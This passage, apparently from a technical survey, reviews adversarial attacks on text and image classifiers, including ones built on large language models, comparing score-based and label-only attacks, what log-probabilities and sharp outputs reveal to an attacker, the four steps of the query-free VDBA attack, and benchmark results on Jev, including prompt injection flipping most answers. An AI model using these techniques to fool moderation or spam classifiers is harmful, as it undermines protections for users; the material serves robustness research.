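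Gradient Confusion is harder to counter with these methods. It adds no randomness, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help. On a vision transformer, the Square attack succeeded on 24.0% of ImageNet photographs with averaging and 30.1% with the Pendulum method. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.1% as the worst case, but the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 33.8% in their main test. The adaptive attacks probably wasted queries on countermeasures that don't apply to this defence.

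### When switching to labels pays

Image researchers often justify ignoring decision-based attacks by the number of queries they need. Chen and colleagues say these attacks need thousands of queries for a useful success rate, while score-based attacks need dozens. To illustrate this, they ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and compared it with the Square attack. The table gives robust accuracy after 2,500 queries. Larger values in the first column mean that the attack can change the image more visibly.

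| Size of change allowed | RamBo (labels), no defence | Square (scores), no defence | Square (scores), AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 18.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 0.3% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 0.02% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 0.01% | 63.5% |

AAA hardly ever changes a label, so RamBo's results should be almost the same with the defence in place. At the two smaller limits, attacking with AAA's misleading scores still works better than attacking with labels alone. Using labels works slightly better at 2.0 and far better at 2.5, so an attacker with 2,500 queries gains from switching to labels only if the larger changes are acceptable.

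The argument that label-only attacks need too many queries is weaker for text, because LBA's random start succeeded far more often than TextFooler when few queries were allowed. Random noise rarely changes an image's label so quickly unless the noise is large. A defence that changes only the scores therefore leaves a text classifier exposed even to attackers who can make few queries, as long as they are allowed to change enough words.

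Recalibration is the better choice against a sharpened text classifier that returns precise scores when the attacker can change only a few words, because it restores the word ranking. If the service rounds its scores to 1 and 0, a label-only attack is the natural alternative. Label-only attacks are also a good choice against defences such as AAA or Dashed Line Defense if the attacker doesn't know the settings and can't run a long search. Against Random Logit Scaling on a two-class task, they don't require averaging.

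Vote ensembles give an attacker less reason to switch to labels alone, because an attacker who starts from random substitutions can use the vote shares to decide which words to restore. From the shares, the attacker can tell whether a rewrite has 52% or 70% of the votes for the wrong class, which is impossible from a single label. Discarding the shares makes sense only when they stay at 0 or 1 throughout the search. If the service hides them, the attacker has to use labels and needs enough queries to check the final text several times.

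## What do classifiers built on large language models show an attacker?

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier by asking it a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The output can be a bare label, a label with a stated confidence, or the log-probabilities of the words the model could write. An attacker learns most from log-probabilities, but in 2026 access to them differs between providers and between models from the same provider.

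### From a written answer to a score

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the service returns only the text, the attacker sees just a label, such as "positive", and needs a decision-based attack.

Some developers prompt the model to include a confidence with the label, such as "positive, 95%". A score-based attack can use that number, but the model generates it as ordinary text, so it may not match the probability the network computed for the label. It also has few digits, so many small edits to the input leave it unchanged.

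A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Services that offer log-probabilities usually give them for the token the model wrote and a few likely alternatives. At the first token of the answer, the attacker can subtract the log-probability of "negative" from that of "positive". The result is the logit gap divided by the temperature, and it is enough for a score-based attack to rank the words.

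Rounding also loses much less information from log-probabilities than from probabilities. The table shows this for the earlier review, "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly", at a temperature of 0.1, for a model that gives practically all the probability to the two label words.

| Text sent to the model | Score for positive, four decimals | Score for negative, four decimals | Log-probability of negative |
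|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | −40.0 |
| Without "superb" | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | −20.0 |
| Without "quickly" | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | −35.0 |

The rounded scores are the same in every row, but the log-probabilities show that "superb" matters more than "quickly". The attacker gets these values only if "negative" is among the tokens the service reports. If the service reports only five tokens, variants such as "Positive" may push "negative" off the list. This is most likely when the output is very sharp. The attacker then knows only that "negative" is less likely than the fifth token.

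Typed decision models, a kind of service that appeared in September 2026, take a text and a question with fixed answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Score-based attacks can use these probabilities if the service reports enough digits.

### What the main services return

OpenAI warns in its current API reference that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The request format in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes a log-probability setting for how many likely tokens to return at each position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer successfully requests 20 from GPT-4.1 nano, an older OpenAI model. The limit was five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

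Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Google Cloud still documents the setting, and LangChain, a library for building on these services, gives its range as 1 to 20 tokens. But a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return log-probabilities, although the older 2.5 Flash does (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another developer found no log-probability fields in Google's newer Interactions API (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

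Companies that host open-weight models often provide token probabilities too. Fireworks has a setting that returns the top tokens, according to LangChain. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two models through a provider that returned only the five most likely first tokens, and reconstructed the class probabilities from those. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can read all its logits.

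The best-known typed decision model is Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. OpenAI has a competing service, which became generally available in October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Both accept yes-or-no questions, choices from a list and ratings on a scale (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026). When Willison asked OpenAI's service whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. An attacker who got 0.0 both before and after an edit would learn nothing from the score.

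### How sharp the probabilities are

Yao and colleagues asked five systems to sort AG News items into four topics. The systems were OpenAI's decision model, an open-weight decision model, two general language models that answered with a letter, and a smaller classifier. Four of the five gave close to certain answers for most unaltered items. On the three systems accessed through a provider, about 95% of answers had a top probability above a threshold of 0.62 to 0.70. The five systems' accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%, so some confident answers were wrong.

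According to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, which is meant to make confidence match accuracy. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI adapted an existing model for speed and did not specially calibrate it.

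A calibrated model can still give sharp outputs. If it is right 99.9% of the time on easy questions, it should report a confidence of about 0.999 on them, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimals. Jev often reports 1.00. On harder texts the probabilities are more spread out. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected texts they had successfully attacked. Before the attacks, Jev gave the correct answers to these texts an average probability of 83.7%, and OpenAI's service gave them 84.6%. The averages are close despite the difference in training, but the comparison is weak evidence about calibration because the researchers built the attacks on Jev and used its answers to select the texts.

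*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a small open decision model that differ only in the second version's 384 extra steps of calibration-aware reinforcement learning. Attacks changed 45.7% of each version's correct answers, and word substitution alone changed 6.2% for the first version and 6.1% for the second. But Hu and colleagues made all the altered texts by attacking Jev, then sent them unchanged to both versions, so the test doesn't show whether calibration makes it easier to search for adversarial examples using a model's own scores.

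### Attacks that need only labels, or no replies at all

The *LBA* experiments included three large language models, each attacked with the smallest query budget. Each cell shows the success rate, then the average share of words changed. The earlier BERT results are included for comparison.

| Dataset (query budget) | BERT | Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (50) | 90.7%, 14.0% | 96.6%, 11.4% | 89.6%, 14.9% | 71.7%, 19.8% |
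| Yelp (200) | 97.1%, 8.2% | 74.7%, 9.8% | 63.1%, 12.9% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

LBA still works on these models, but GPT-4o is harder to fool than BERT. On Yelp, the successful attacks on GPT-4o changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 words in a review of average length. That many substitutions may well alter the meaning, and volunteers and GPT-4o checked only the texts that LBA made to fool BERT. It's also unclear which OpenAI model the researchers attacked, because the version they name, GPT-4o-mini-tts, is a text-to-speech model.

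An attack known as VDBA doesn't query the victim at all. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, assume that the attacker has only the texts to be altered, without their labels. The attack has four steps:

1. It turns the texts into vectors and sorts them into two clusters.
2. It trains a substitute classifier to tell the clusters apart, then divides each cluster again and trains more substitutes on the parts.
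3. It runs five existing attacks on every substitute.
4. It discards rewrites that lower a substitute's confidence by less than 0.35 or have a similarity to the original below 0.85, then picks the best of the rest.

The clusters don't have to match the victim model's classes. Wang and colleagues assume a rewrite that moves a text out of a broad group, such as cheerful texts, will often move it out of a narrower class too.

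On SST5, which grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, VDBA succeeded on 35.4% of texts against GPT-4o and 46.0% against Qwen2, an open-weight model. On a task with six emotions as the classes, the rates were 27.7% and 36.4%. VDBA doesn't use probabilities, so sharp outputs can't hinder it. CT-GAT, an older attack that doesn't use them either, succeeded on between 16.2% and 27.4% of texts in the same four tests. A change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success on SST5, and a slight change in the text's meaning could cause that.

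### Why a changed label needs a baseline

A language model can give different labels to identical requests, partly because it samples its answer at random. The LBA experiments used LLaMA 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of this randomness. If a model picks one label 60% of the time and another 40% at a temperature of 1, it picks the first about 98% of the time at 0.1. The remaining randomness occurs close to the decision boundary, where label-only attacks tend to finish.

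A longer search is also more likely to get a wrong answer by chance. Hu and colleagues sent Jev unaltered questions that it had answered correctly before, and 4 of 2,388 replies (0.17%) were wrong. If that risk were the same for every query, a search of 256 queries would have a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong answer by accident. An attack that stopped at that answer would record a success even if its edit had no effect.

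Hu and colleagues therefore send each finished text three more times and require at least two wrong answers. Lan and colleagues send each unaltered text eight times and count how often at least one answer is wrong. This happened for at most 2.1% of texts in their main datasets, but for 10% in a set of 30 questions about security incidents, which makes TextFooler's 20% success rate on that set much less impressive. The LBA and VDBA results for large models have no such baseline, so some of their successes may be noise.

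### Word substitution against Jev

JevAdvBench has 862 questions on tasks such as content moderation and customer support. Its word-level attack replaces the most important words with synonyms, using Jev's probabilities to guide the search, with up to 256 queries per question. It changed 9.1% of Jev's originally correct answers, and successful searches took a median of 109 queries. The same rewrites, without further search, changed between 3.2% and 10.4% of correct answers on eight open decision models. Prompt injection, in which the attacker adds an instruction to the text, changed up to 92.0% of Jev's correct answers.

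The figure of 9.1% excludes rewrites that changed the correct answer. Language models reviewed every rewrite and rejected 31% of those from the word-level attack. Without the review, the success rate would have been 27.5%. Most earlier studies of word substitution had no check this strict, so their results for BERT aren't directly comparable with the 9.1%. The review isn't fully reliable. Another model labelled about 50 successful attacks as a check and agreed with the reviewers on about three quarters of them.

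Sharp scores may have hindered this attack. One question in the benchmark asks what information would answer "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" The word-level search ended with "In what manner many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?", and Jev still gave the right answer with a confidence of 1.00. If the score stayed at exactly 1.00 throughout, the search had no change in score to guide it. Hu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Searching still helped overall. With one edit per question, attacks that reworded the text succeeded only 0.8% of the time, though some of that difference comes from the search having more attempts.

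Lan and colleagues ran several older attacks on Jev, again using its probabilities, and also ran Charmer, which inserts, deletes or replaces single characters. Each cell in the table gives the success rate before and after a check that required two other language models to both give the original answer to the altered text. MMLU contains multiple-choice knowledge questions, and PromptShield tests whether a model can detect injected instructions.

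| Dataset | TextFooler | Particle swarm | DeepWordBug | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 30.6%, 12.2% | 64.3%, 13.3% | 22.4%, 18.4% | 94.9%, 59.2% |
| MMLU | 83.8%, 6.9% | 92.2%, 19.1% | 52.9%, 11.8% | 95.1%, 28.4% |
| PromptShield | 34.8%, 15.7% | 37.1%, 21.3% | 5.6%, 3.4% | 92.1%, 56.2% |
| SMS Spam | 11.3%, 2.1% | 23.7%, 8.2% | 14.4%, 3.1% | 83.5%, 50.5% |
| Average queries | 329 | 2,027 | 115 | 5,756 |

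After the check, the two word-level attacks succeeded on 2.1% to 21.3% of texts, which fits the 9.1% in JevAdvBench. Charmer did far better on every dataset, but it used far more queries, and Lan and colleagues didn't give the attacks equal budgets. The check may be too strict in some cases, because it rejects any attack whose edit also fools one of the two checking models, even if a person would still understand the text correctly.

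Charmer could have succeeded even if Jev's scores were a poor guide. In one film review, it changed "awful" to "aiful", and the probability of the correct label, "negative", fell from 100.0% to 12.0%. That review is 41 characters long, so there are about 2,200 ways to insert, delete or replace one character using the 26 letters. An attacker who saw only labels could try them all with fewer than half the queries that Charmer used on average.

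The texts that fooled Jev were much less effective on other models. Charmer's texts that passed the check had a success rate of 93.1% on Jev but only 12.9% to 28.2% on five other decision models.

### What carries over from smaller classifiers

Changing only the reported scores can't stop a label-only attack on a language model either. LBA's results also show that starting from random substitutions can work on much larger models, though it changes more words. Scores still help attack at least some of these models, since Belde and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3 relied on its confidence.

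Recalibration should also work on classifiers built on large language models if the attacker gets log-probabilities for all the classes, but none of the attacks on language models described here used it.

None of these experiments compares score-based and label-only attacks on the same large model. The LBA experiments on LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o were all label-only, while both benchmarks used probabilities to guide their searches on Jev. So a label-only attack with a random start might change more of Jev's answers than JevAdvBench's word-level search did, especially where the confidence stays at 1.00.
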